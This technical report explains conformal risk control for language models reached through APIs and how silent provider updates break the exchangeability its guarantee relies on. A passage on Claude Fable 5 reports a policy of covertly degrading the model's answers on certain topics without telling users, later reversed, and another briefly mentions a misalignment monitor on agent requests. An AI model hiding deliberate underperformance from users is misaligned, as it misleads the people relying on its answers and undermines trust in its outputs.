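# Conformal Risk Control and Silent Model Updates Behind an LLM API

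## Conformal risk control for a model reached through an API

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a threshold on a model's outputs so that the expected loss from its mistakes stays below a level the user has chosen. It grew out of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Like those techniques, it is attractive mainly because it assumes nothing about how the model works or how good it is. The user runs the model on examples with known answers and computes the threshold from the results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that a threshold chosen this way controls the expected loss on the next example, however many examples the user started with.

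Conformal risk control suits a language model behind an API because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. The provider runs the model on its own machines, and the customer reaches it only by sending requests to an endpoint, which consists of an address and a model name. Each request carries a prompt, the text the model is to answer, and the endpoint returns a response. Some endpoints also return log probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it produced. The customer never gets the weights and doesn't control when the provider changes what runs behind the name. The next section covers unannounced changes of this kind, called silent updates. This section assumes that the model stays the same.

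Each request also has a confidence score and a label. The customer computes the score from the model's outputs, and a higher score should mean a more trustworthy response. A common method is to send the same question several times and count how many of the responses agree. The label records whether the response was right, and may come from a person, a reference answer or an automated test. Labeling usually takes money or effort, so the customer knows the labels for a calibration set but not for ordinary traffic.

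Conformal risk control uses the score only to rank the answers and finds the cut-off from the labelled examples, so the score does not have to be a calibrated probability. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, ran six open-weight models on eight datasets and found average confidence between 74% and 97% on tasks where the actual risk ranged from 3% to 80%. A rule like "show the answer if confidence is above 90%" would therefore be a poor guide to the actual risk.

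### The rule and the guarantee

Write λ for the threshold, with larger values more cautious, and L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) for the losses on the n calibration examples when the threshold is λ. Let B be the largest possible loss and α the target level, the risk the user is willing to accept. The rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues takes λ̂ to be the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

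The extra B is the largest possible loss on the next request, used because the actual loss is not yet known. If no λ satisfies the inequality, λ̂ is set to λmax, the most cautious setting available.

Their Theorem 1 then states that

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where Lₙ₊₁ is the loss on the next request. Four of its conditions concern the loss. It can never exceed B. It must not rise as λ rises, so that more caution never makes an outcome worse, and the most cautious setting must bring it to α or below (refusing to answer usually brings it to zero). It must also be right-continuous in λ, a technicality about which side of a jump the threshold itself falls on, and one that turns out to matter in the example below.

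The remaining condition is that the calibration examples and the next request must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Nothing about the next request may distinguish it as the new one. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent sequences. A later section explains the proof, including the step that uses this condition.

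The guarantee requires no condition on the model or the quality of the score, and it holds for any calibration set size n, not only in the limit of large n. But it can be trivial when n is small. With B = 1 and α = 0.10, the inequality needs 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10 even when every calibration loss is zero, so anyone with fewer than nine examples ends up at λmax and shows nothing.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that, for independent examples and non-negative losses whose jumps do not concentrate at particular thresholds, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). The user therefore gets almost exactly the risk they asked for, which is efficient but leaves very little slack to absorb a change in the model.

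### A system that withholds doubtful answers

This report uses one example throughout: a system that sends each question to a hosted model, computes a confidence score for the answer, and shows the answer only if the score exceeds λ. Otherwise it returns "I don't know." The loss is 1 when the system shows a wrong answer and 0 in every other case. Because λ affects only whether the answer is shown, raising λ can change the loss from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1.

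Take n = 199 calibration questions, α = 0.10 and B = 1. The rule asks for the smallest λ at which

(number of wrong answers shown + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.10,

so on the calibration set the system may show at most 19 wrong answers. Finding λ̂ takes no more than a sort. Suppose the model got 60 of the 199 questions wrong. List those 60 by confidence, highest first, and λ̂ is the score of the twentieth. Showing only answers that score strictly above it lets exactly 19 wrong ones through, if no two scores tie. Here the right-continuity condition does its work. A system that also showed answers scoring exactly λ̂ would let the twentieth through and break the inequality.

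The guarantee bounds the share of *all requests* that end with a wrong answer on the screen. People easily misread it as a bound on the error rate among the answers shown, which can be much higher. If 100 of the 199 calibration answers score above λ̂, then 19 of those 100 are wrong, so the error rate among displayed answers is 19% under a guarantee of 10%. A system that showed one answer in ten, all of them wrong, would still meet the guarantee.

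Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the loss per request the marginal deployment risk and the loss per released answer the selective deployment risk. They recommend the marginal version when total harm must stay within a fixed limit. Over m requests, it caps the expected total loss at αm, so 10,000 questions should produce no more than 1,000 displayed errors on average when α = 0.1. The selective version fits when every released answer has to be low-risk, as with a radiology report that goes to a clinician.

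*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains why the original rule fails when applied directly to the selective error rate. For a target selective error rate of α, the loss per request is 1 for a wrong answer shown, 0 for a right answer shown, and α for an answer withheld. Raising the threshold past a right answer then increases the loss from 0 to α, so the loss is not monotone. For non-monotone losses in general, the original rule can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with stability, a measure of how much the risk changes when the next request is added to the calibration data or left out of it. For this loss, the risk can exceed α by at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold shifts when one example is dropped. With the numbers above, that comes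 to 0.009 for each place. A score that ranks answers sensibly should keep K small, but the user has to estimate it, so the rule no longer gives a clean finite-sample guarantee.

If a model is wrong on a share μ of requests and the error rate among shown answers must not exceed α, Kotte shows that any method must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers. In the running example, with μ around 0.30 and α = 0.10, that is about 22%. The marginal guarantee limits shown errors as a share of all requests, so withholding 20% would be enough if the score picked out wrong answers perfectly, which no real score does. The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but a poor score makes the system much less useful. If the score were pure noise, the system would have to withhold two answers in three to reduce shown errors from 30% to 10% of all requests.

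### What the expectation averages over

The expectation E in Theorem 1 is taken over the draws of both the calibration set and the next request. If many customers each collected their own 199 questions, computed their own λ̂ and served one request, at most 10% of those requests would end in a displayed error. But a real customer calibrates once and then serves thousands of requests with the same λ̂. If the model happened to do better on the calibration questions than it usually does, the threshold is too low for every request that follows.

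*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents a result of Vovk's that gives the exact size of this effect. For continuous scores, the long-run success rate of a threshold from one fixed calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on the interval from 0 to 1. In the running example, the true risk at λ̂ follows Beta(20, 180), which has a mean of exactly 0.10 and a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 201), or about 0.021. About 47% of calibration sets therefore yield a threshold whose true risk is above the target, and roughly one in twenty yields a risk above 0.137. At a risk of 0.137, a customer making 10,000 requests should expect about 1,370 displayed errors instead of 1,000, even though every condition of the theorem is satisfied.

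The Beta law applies when the threshold binds. If the model is wrong on only 8% of requests, no threshold can push the risk above 8%, and when scores tie, as counts of agreeing responses do, the risk tends to be lower than the law gives. The law also requires a stronger assumption than the theorem. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the law for independent draws from one distribution and point out that exchangeability alone would not be enough, because a merely exchangeable calibration set need not resemble the traffic that follows it.

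The spread narrows with more calibration data, but only in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration examples, with which the true risk for α = 0.10 typically lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The spread was similar in a *Conformal Risk Control* experiment on outlining polyps in medical images. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, the risk averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Part of that variation comes from measuring the risk on only 781 images.

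A customer who wants the particular threshold they deploy to be safe can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as a true risk of at most 0.10 for nine calibration sets out of ten. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates uses the Beta distribution to get this guarantee, running the same rule at a stricter nominal level. With 199 examples, the level drops to 0.075, and the number of wrong answers the system may show during calibration drops from 19 to 14. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, is cruder and would allow only 4. Both methods make the system withhold more answers.

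A measured risk of 0.13 after some months of service might mean that the model has changed, or that, through ordinary bad luck, the threshold's risk was that high from the start.

### Conformal prediction as a special case

Conformal prediction in its usual form returns a set of candidate answers and aims for the right one to be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. It starts from a score s(x, y) that is large when answer y fits prompt x badly, and the set contains every y with s(x, y) ≤ λ. Miscoverage is the event that the set lacks the right answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of *Conformal Risk Control*, take miscoverage as the loss, 1 if s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) > λ and 0 otherwise, and put it into the rule. The condition becomes

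(number of calibration scores above λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the smallest λ that meets it is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is precisely the cut-off conformal prediction uses. For n = 199 and α = 0.10 it is the 180th smallest score, with 19 above it.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives the reverse step, which explains the 19. Any monotone loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 reduces to conformal prediction if each example's score is the smallest λ at which its loss is zero. In the running example, that score is the answer's confidence if the answer is wrong and the lowest possible threshold if it is right. A law about coverage therefore carries over to a system that produces no sets. The general method is most useful for graded losses, such as the fraction of fields a model gets wrong when it fills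 in a form.

### Uses that need only the API

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied the running example's loss and rule to Google's Gemini Pro. One version takes the model's most likely answer, samples ten more, and prompts the model to identify which of the ten agree with the first. The score is the number that agree, and computing it requires only text input and output. A variant that needs less computation requests the count in a single query and averages the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, which requires logprobs. Compared with using the answer's logprob as the score, counting agreement led the system to withhold far fewer answers on a dataset with long responses and worked about equally well on short trivia questions.

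Their labels also came partly from the model. For the long responses, they asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how well an answer matched the reference, and counted 7 or more as correct. After checking 100 cases by hand, they concluded that the true error rate might be up to five percentage points above the measured one. That is a large gap for a target of 10%, and it can be larger. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) calibrated systems that turn questions into database queries, using a confidence score that needs only sampled queries and their results. They labelled an answer correct if it returned the same result as a reference query on the benchmark's own database. Two experts then judged the answers without knowing the automatic verdicts. At a nominal risk level of 0.10, the risk by the experts' labels was 0.200 for one model and 0.172 for another. This is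 consistent with the theorem, because the guarantee covers the loss as the calibration labels define it, and these labels were too lenient.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, built the set-valued version for models whose APIs return no logprobs, and report that it mostly outperformed conformal methods that use logprobs on question answering. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, put a gate at the API boundary. The gate embeds a small batch of responses as vectors, scores each response by how well it lines up with the rest, and uses the scores to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it, ask again or pass the case on. They ran the same pipeline on models served through OpenAI, Together and Gemini. The gate needs labels only during calibration, which Pang and colleagues count as an advantage because live traffic then adds no labeling cost. However,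 the operator can't observe losses once the gate is running, only scores.

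## What a silent model update changes

A silent update is any unannounced change on the provider's side that alters the distribution of responses to the same request. Two identical requests can get different responses without any update, because most applications sample each token at random and the logprobs themselves also vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and got logprobs that fluctuated around a steady average. The server processes requests in batches, so one customer's logprobs depend slightly on what other customers are sending, and successive requests often run on different hardware. This variation is already part of the distribution the customer calibrated on, whereas an update changes that distribution.

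"Unannounced" is a loose term here, because some of the changes described below were listed in a changelog. A changelog entry sends no signal to a running program, and a team that misses the entry is no better off than if the provider had announced nothing.

### Kinds of update

Silent updates differ in which responses they touch and in how they arrive.

| Change | Responses affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|
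| New weights under the same name | All, though many may barely differ | A sudden switch, or staged as servers change over |
| Moved alias (a convenience name that points to the newest version) | All requests that use the alias | Sudden, soon after a release |
| Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money), new hardware or new serving software | All responses from the affected servers | Often staged, server by server |
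| Altered system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) | All responses in that product, most of all on topics the instructions mention | Sudden |
| Routing to another model | Only the requests the router diverts | Can rise and fall with load |
| Filters or reduced capability | Only prompts that trigger them | Sudden, and again each time the provider adjusts the trigger |

Chauvin and colleagues list motives for most of these. A provider may want faster inference, a fix for a new jailbreak or lower costs, and it might switch to a lighter model at peak hours. Such switching complicates calibration, because a customer who runs all 199 calibration questions in one quiet hour might never sample the model that answers at midday.

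Outsiders have difficulty learning which kind of change a provider has made. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers eventually flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints.

### What providers promise

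Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot of the weights and that a new version always gets a new ID. Since the 4.6 generation of Claude, IDs such as claude-sonnet-4-6 have carried no date. They are still fixed snapshots, though they can be mistaken for pointers to the latest version. For earlier models, the dated name is the snapshot, and the short name is an alias that can move. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases usually moved less than a week after a new release, and recommended dated names for production.

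OpenAI also offers both fixed snapshots and aliases whose underlying model can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates between late June and late November 2026 to chat-latest, an alias that follows the model in ChatGPT. Each entry recommends a different model for production use. In a 2025 version of its API reference, OpenAI classed differences between snapshots in how a model responds to prompts as backward-compatible, and advised customers to pin a version and run their own evaluations. Backward-compatible here means that the customer's code still runs, but a threshold can become wrong even when every request succeeds.

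Even a stable snapshot is eventually retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice at six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten all of these periods. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, sixteen months after the date in the snapshot's name. Retirement is announced, unlike a silent update, but the calibration still stops applying when the snapshot shuts down. The customer can keep the questions and reference answers, but must run the questions through the replacement model and compute a new threshold.

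Some APIs return a backend identifier with each response, usually in a field called system_fingerprint. Microsoft warns customers that a fixed random seed does not guarantee identical outputs, and tells them to watch this field for backend changes. xAI's *Fingerprint* describes the value as an identifier for the backend's current configuration, including model parameters and server settings. The value is worth logging, but the developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that the field is optional and can be empty, and that a new value shows only that something changed. An unchanged value is even weaker evidence, because the provider decides what the identifier covers.

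### What a pinned name leaves out

Anthropic's promise covers the model's weights and configuration but not the serving infrastructure, in which the company includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. Anthropic expects infrastructure updates to cause only "minor differences in observable behavior", and says they are the most likely explanation when a stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly. This is a large exclusion for anyone relying on a threshold, because it covers the last two rows of the table and much of the third row.

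An update can make a calibrated threshold out of date within days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept the model names and recommended in its changelog that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. A customer who calibrated a receipt-reading system on September 23 and missed the changelog entry could have kept using a threshold set for the faulty version.

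### Documented cases

In a widely cited study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The study compared explicitly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues note, so Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) are mistaken when they cite it in *Test Before You Deploy* as a drop without any version change. The result shows how much a successor can differ from the model it replaces, which is a good reason to worry when an alias is moved to a new model, but it is not evidence that OpenAI altered a model under a fixed name.

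Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 are much better evidence, and none of them involved new weights. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's postmortem, which describes three overlapping bugs. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5, but a load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The second, a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs (Google's AI chips), corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about four days and of Sonnet 4 for about nine. The third, a compiler bug in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

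The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. The 16% was therefore an average over customers, some of whom would have seen no bad answers and others a long run of them.

Customers learned of these faults slowly. Willison (2025), quoting Anthropic's status page on September 9, gives August 5 to September 4 as the dates of the first fault. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company did not announce that it had found the root causes until September 12, when it also added Opus 3 to the affected models. Anthropic said that it never intentionally lowers quality in response to demand. That may well be true, but an accidental change puts a threshold at the same risk as a deliberate one. Pinning would not have helped, because the faults were in the servers. Anthropic's documentation recommended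 pinned names for consistent behavior and used Sonnet 4's dated ID as its example.

The layer a customer calibrates on also matters. InfoQ (2026) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026 to three changes in the product around the model, including a caching bug. Each change affected a different part of the traffic. The API and the weights were unaffected, so systems that called the API directly needed no fix.

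A provider can also change a model's behavior without retraining it by editing the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. These incidents affected the chatbot on X, and API customers usually write their own system prompt, so the threat to a calibrated system is less direct. But they show that one person inside a provider can change responses for everyone using a product, without any release process a customer could follow.

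### Claude Fable 5 and changes that touch only some prompts

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards against its use in building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's testing and safeguards. For requests on topics such as pretraining pipelines or chip design, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or applying a small fine-tuned adjustment to its weights, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

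The next day, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company then told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. Under the new rules in Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated June 11, users of the apps learn which model answered. The main API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a structured reason, but developers can opt in to an automatic fallback, which is recorded in the response object.

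It is debatable whether the original safeguard counts as a silent update. Fable 5 shipped with it, and the system card disclosed the practice, so a customer who calibrated on launch day calibrated on the restricted model. However, each individual intervention was hidden. The replacement, a few days after launch, was clearly an update, but a very public one.

A blocked request produces no answer, so a system that withholds doubtful answers can return "I don't know" with a loss of 0. A covertly weakened model still produces an answer, which looks like any other but is more likely to be wrong.

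The share of all traffic that a filter flags is also a poor guide to its effect on one customer. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners without these safeguards, so comparing their scores shows roughly how much the full set of safeguards affects performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, the gap is negligible, with Fable 5 at 80.0% and Mythos 5 at 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 84.3% against Mythos 5's 88%. Anthropic said at launch that it had put robustness and coverage first in order to release the model sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. The set of requests that trigger the safeguards was therefore likely to change, and since safety classifiers are part of the serving infrastructure,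 it could change under the same model ID.

Similarly, OpenAI uses a monitor on some GPT-6 Astra requests to check agent work for signs of misalignment, and the monitor can stop a conversation for review.

### Managing updates from the customer's side

The usual engineering answer is to test each version of a hosted model before adopting it, as with any other software dependency. Chishti and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The customer writes a "production contract" that states what the application needs, sorts test prompts into categories by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and sets up a gate that triggers a review when any category falls below its threshold. In their coding assistant example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, JSON output must always be valid, and security checks must find no violations.

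Separate categories are useful because averages hide regressions. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues had earlier described "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, even as the overall score improves. Chishti and colleagues saw something similar when they ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Authentication and SQL tasks stayed stable, while tasks with structured JSON output drifted more. Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its output in extra metadata, which would break a program written to handle only the bare result.

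They also report a possible silent update. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. This is thin evidence, because ordinary randomness would explain it just as well. They found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, and they worked by hand through a web interface that exposes no fixed version identifiers.

The larger problem is that a gate works only on updates the customer can refuse. It suits a planned move from a retiring snapshot to its successor, while both are available to compare. After a silent update, the new behavior is already live, and a customer whose test fails can only fall back to something else. Chishti and colleagues also chose their pass marks by intuition, and they leave open how to set them statistically when outputs vary from run to run.

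### Which parts of the system can change

In a calibrated system, the answering model, the confidence scorer and the model that judges whether answers are right may all sit behind an API. One endpoint can fill all three roles, as Gemini Pro did in the abstention system of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. A single update can then change the answers, the confidence scores and the correctness judgments at once. If each role uses a different provider, the system is subject to three update schedules.

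If the answering model changes, the responses change, and so do their losses and scores. If only the scorer changes, the answers are as good as before, but λ̂ was calibrated on the old scorer's scale. A new scorer that gives every answer slightly higher confidence would let more wrong answers pass the same threshold. A scorer can also become unavailable. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so a customer who scores answers by their logprobs can't keep using that method after switching to it.

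The judge defines the loss. Once the customer has labelled the calibration set and fixed the threshold, a change in the judge doesn't affect live traffic, but any labels collected later are no longer comparable with the earlier ones. If the judge changes during labelling, the calibration set itself mixes two definitions of a wrong answer. Anthropic ran into this problem with DRACO, a benchmark of research reports that a model grades against expert rubrics. The original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with the published ones. According to the benchmark's paper, the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems. A stable ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but a threshold depends on the absolute number of wrong answers, and the target in the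 running example is only 10%.

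## Where the proof needs exchangeability, and why an update breaks it

Only one step in the proof of Theorem 1 uses exchangeability. The other steps hold for any list of loss functions that meets the conditions on the loss, even if the model changes just before the last entry. Such an update can therefore invalidate only the step that uses exchangeability.

A loss function here gives the loss on one request at every possible threshold. In the running example, if the model answers wrongly with confidence 0.8, the loss is 1 at every threshold below 0.8 and 0 at 0.8 and above. If the model answers correctly, the loss is 0 at every threshold.

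### The proof, step by step

Angelopoulos and colleagues compare λ̂ with a second threshold, λ′, which nobody could compute in practice because it uses the loss on the next request. It is the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + Lₙ₊₁(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. λ′ is never larger than λ̂. The rule for λ̂ has B in the place where this inequality has Lₙ₊₁(λ), and the loss never exceeds B. Any threshold that satisfies the rule therefore satisfies this inequality too. If no threshold satisfies the rule, λ̂ is λmax, and λ′ can't be above that.
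2. The loss on the next request is no higher at λ̂ than at λ′, because the loss never rises as the threshold rises.
3. The expected loss on the next request at λ′ is at most α. Imagine an observer who sees all n + 1 loss functions in a heap, with no sign of which one belongs to the next request. The heap alone determines λ′, since an average doesn't depend on order. **Under exchangeability, the next request's loss function is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 in the heap.** Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average over the heap, which the definition of λ′ keeps at or below α. (Right-continuity ensures that the average meets α at λ′ itself, and not only just above it.)
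4. Step 3 holds for every possible heap, so it holds on average. Combined with step 2, this gives E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α.

With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.10, λ′ is the smallest threshold at which the system shows at most 20 wrong answers across all 200 questions, meaning the calibration questions plus the next one. The next question is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that the system shows a wrong answer to it at λ′ is at most 20/200, or 0.10.

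### The same proof after an update

Suppose the provider replaces the model between calibration and the next request. The new model still answers 70% of questions correctly, but it reports higher confidence in every answer than the old model ever did. Every answer's confidence is now above λ̂, so the system shows them all, and the risk rises from 10% to 30%.

Steps 1 and 2 still hold, and so does part of step 3. At λ′ the system shows at most 20 wrong answers to the 200 questions, so the average loss over the heap is at most 0.10. But the next request is no longer a random member of the heap. Whenever the new model answers it incorrectly, that answer is the most confident wrong answer in the heap, so the system is certain to show it. The expected loss on the next request is 0.30, but the proof requires it to equal the heap average.

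The update changed the model but not the questions or the right answers. Even if the customer drew all 200 questions at random from one pool, so that the pairs of prompt and true answer were exchangeable, the losses would not be, because each loss also depends on the model that produced the response.

This distinction is easy to miss because the literature states the theorem both ways. The original paper assumes exchangeable loss functions. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes exchangeable data points and gets the losses by applying one fixed function to every point. For conformal prediction with a pretrained model, the textbook states explicitly that the calibration points and the next point must be exchangeable conditional on the data used to build the score. A customer of a hosted model can usually accept that condition, as long as a single model processes all n + 1 points.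 After an update, the last point goes through a different function from the first n.

The change doesn't have to involve new weights. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied only quantization and temperature, across eight small language models and four datasets. These changes altered the distribution of the conformal scores, so tests run under matched settings overstated how reliable the system would be in deployment.

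However, some updates leave the proof valid. A new version might phrase its answers differently but get the same questions wrong with the same confidence, so the losses stay the same. In the running example, the loss does not depend on the confidence of a *correct* answer, so an update could lower all of those confidences, and make the system withhold many good answers, without affecting the guarantee. When requests are independent, whether an update breaks the proof depends on whether the next loss function has the same distribution as the calibration ones.

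### Losing the proof without losing control of the risk

When step 3 fails, the theorem no longer bounds the risk, but the risk may still be below α. Write R_old(λ) and R_new(λ) for the expected loss of the old and new models at threshold λ. Suppose the new model is no worse at any threshold, so that R_new(λ) ≤ R_old(λ) for every λ, and suppose the next request is independent of the calibration set. Then

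E[R_new(λ̂)] ≤ E[R_old(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where the expectation averages over calibration sets. The second inequality is Theorem 1 applied to the old model, for which it is still true. The first is the no-worse condition applied at whatever λ̂ the calibration produced.

A more accurate model can fail this condition if it makes more confident errors. Suppose an update cuts the share of wrong answers from 30% to 15% but gives every answer high confidence. The system then shows every wrong answer, and the risk rises from 10% to 15%. A customer who monitored only accuracy would see an improvement. Conversely, a model that gets 40% of questions wrong fails the condition at the lowest thresholds, where the system shows everything, but may still be safe at λ̂ if it reports low confidence when it is wrong. The condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary. For a customer who has already fixed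 λ̂, only the new model's risk at that value matters.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that reusing an old threshold with a new prompt template gave a risk above the 0.10 target for one template (0.203) and below it for another (0.078).

Most ways of comparing two models don't test the no-worse condition. Model equality tests check whether the two differ at all, and *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) objects that every useful update makes a model differ. A positive result is a reason to distrust the proof, but it doesn't show whether the risk rose or fell. The paper proposes a certificate that bounds how often decisions change outside a region the developer declared before the update. It counts improvements as well as failures, so it doesn't show the direction of the risk either. Regression tests and negative-flip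 rates come closer because they measure deterioration. However, a flip from right to wrong raises the loss only if the system shows the wrong answer, and an answer that was already wrong can also raise the loss if its confidence increases.

### Cases that are harder to classify

Random sampling at fixed settings preserves exchangeability, because the randomness is part of each example and has the same distribution for all n + 1. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proves this for a method that asks each question several times, usually ten, ranks the distinct answers by frequency and records how far down the ranking an acceptable one lies. The samples for one question may depend on each other. But the customer has to use the same procedure throughout. Taking a fixed number of samples during calibration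 and stopping early in service breaks exchangeability even if the provider changes nothing.

Routing between two models also preserves exchangeability if each request independently goes to model A with probability 0.9 and to model B with probability 0.1. The router and the two models together behave like a single random model. The guarantee then covers the average risk across both models, but not the risk of each model separately. For example, a risk of 8% on A and 28% on B averages to 10%, which meets a 10% target even though requests that reach B have nearly three times that risk.

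Under sticky routing, which featured in Anthropic's 2025 faults, exchangeability depends on whether the customer stays with the same model after calibration. Suppose the router assigns a customer's whole calibration run to one model, chosen with the same 90:10 odds. If that model also serves the customer's live traffic, the losses are exchangeable, because any mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable (see the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues). Here the mixture is over which model the customer got. If the router draws again after calibration, exchangeability fails, because the calibration losses all share a model and the next loss may come from the other one. This happens even though every request, taken alone, has the same 90:10 odds. Suppose the risk is 10% when the same model serves both calibration and live traffic, B has a risk of 30% at a threshold calibrated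 on A, and A has a risk of 3% at a threshold calibrated on B. The overall risk is then 0.82 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.03, or about 11%.

If routing varies by hour, a customer who calibrated in one quiet hour has no guarantee. Spreading the calibration requests over the day restores the guarantee, provided that their times follow the same distribution as the times of live requests and that the daily pattern doesn't change. The time of day is then random, like the question, and the guarantee applies to a request at a random time. It doesn't apply to a request known to arrive at noon, because that request is not exchangeable with the calibration requests, and the risk at noon could be above α every day.

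A rollout in the middle of calibration breaks exchangeability. Suppose the provider switches to the overconfident model after the customer has run 120 of the 199 calibration questions. The new model will certainly answer the next request, but there is only a 79 in 199 chance that it answered a calibration question picked at random. Shuffling the calibration set doesn't help, because the next request still differs from the rest in this way. The new model gets about 24 of its 79 questions wrong, each with more confidence than any earlier answer. The rule allows 19 displayed errors in total, and all 19 now come from those 79 questions (assuming the new scores still differ from one another), so the new model's displayed-error rate is 24%. A customer who knows when the switch happened can discard the first 120 questions and apply the rule to the other 79, which are exchangeable with the next request.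 The rule then allows 7 displayed errors.

The mixture argument used for sticky routing does not cover an update at a random, unknown time. It requires every component of the mixture to be exchangeable, and a sequence that switches from the old model to the new one at a given point is not. Averaging over the possible switching points does not make the sequence exchangeable either. Members of an exchangeable sequence must all have the same distribution, but if the update is equally likely to arrive just before any of the 200 requests, the first request has a 1 in 200 chance of being handled by the new model, the hundredth has an even chance, and the last is certain to be.

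The customer can still average the risk over the uncertainty about an update. If there is a 5% chance that the provider switches to the overconfident model between calibration and the next request, the average risk is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.11. But if the provider did make the update, the customer's risk is 0.30.

### When the judge changes

If only the judge changes after calibration, the guarantee still holds for errors as the old judge defined them. Losses that the new judge assigns to live requests are not exchangeable with the calibration losses, so a measured risk of 0.15 might mean only that the new judge is stricter. Under the same no-worse condition, where the new judge never rejects an answer that the old one would have accepted, the risk by the new judge's labels is also at most α.

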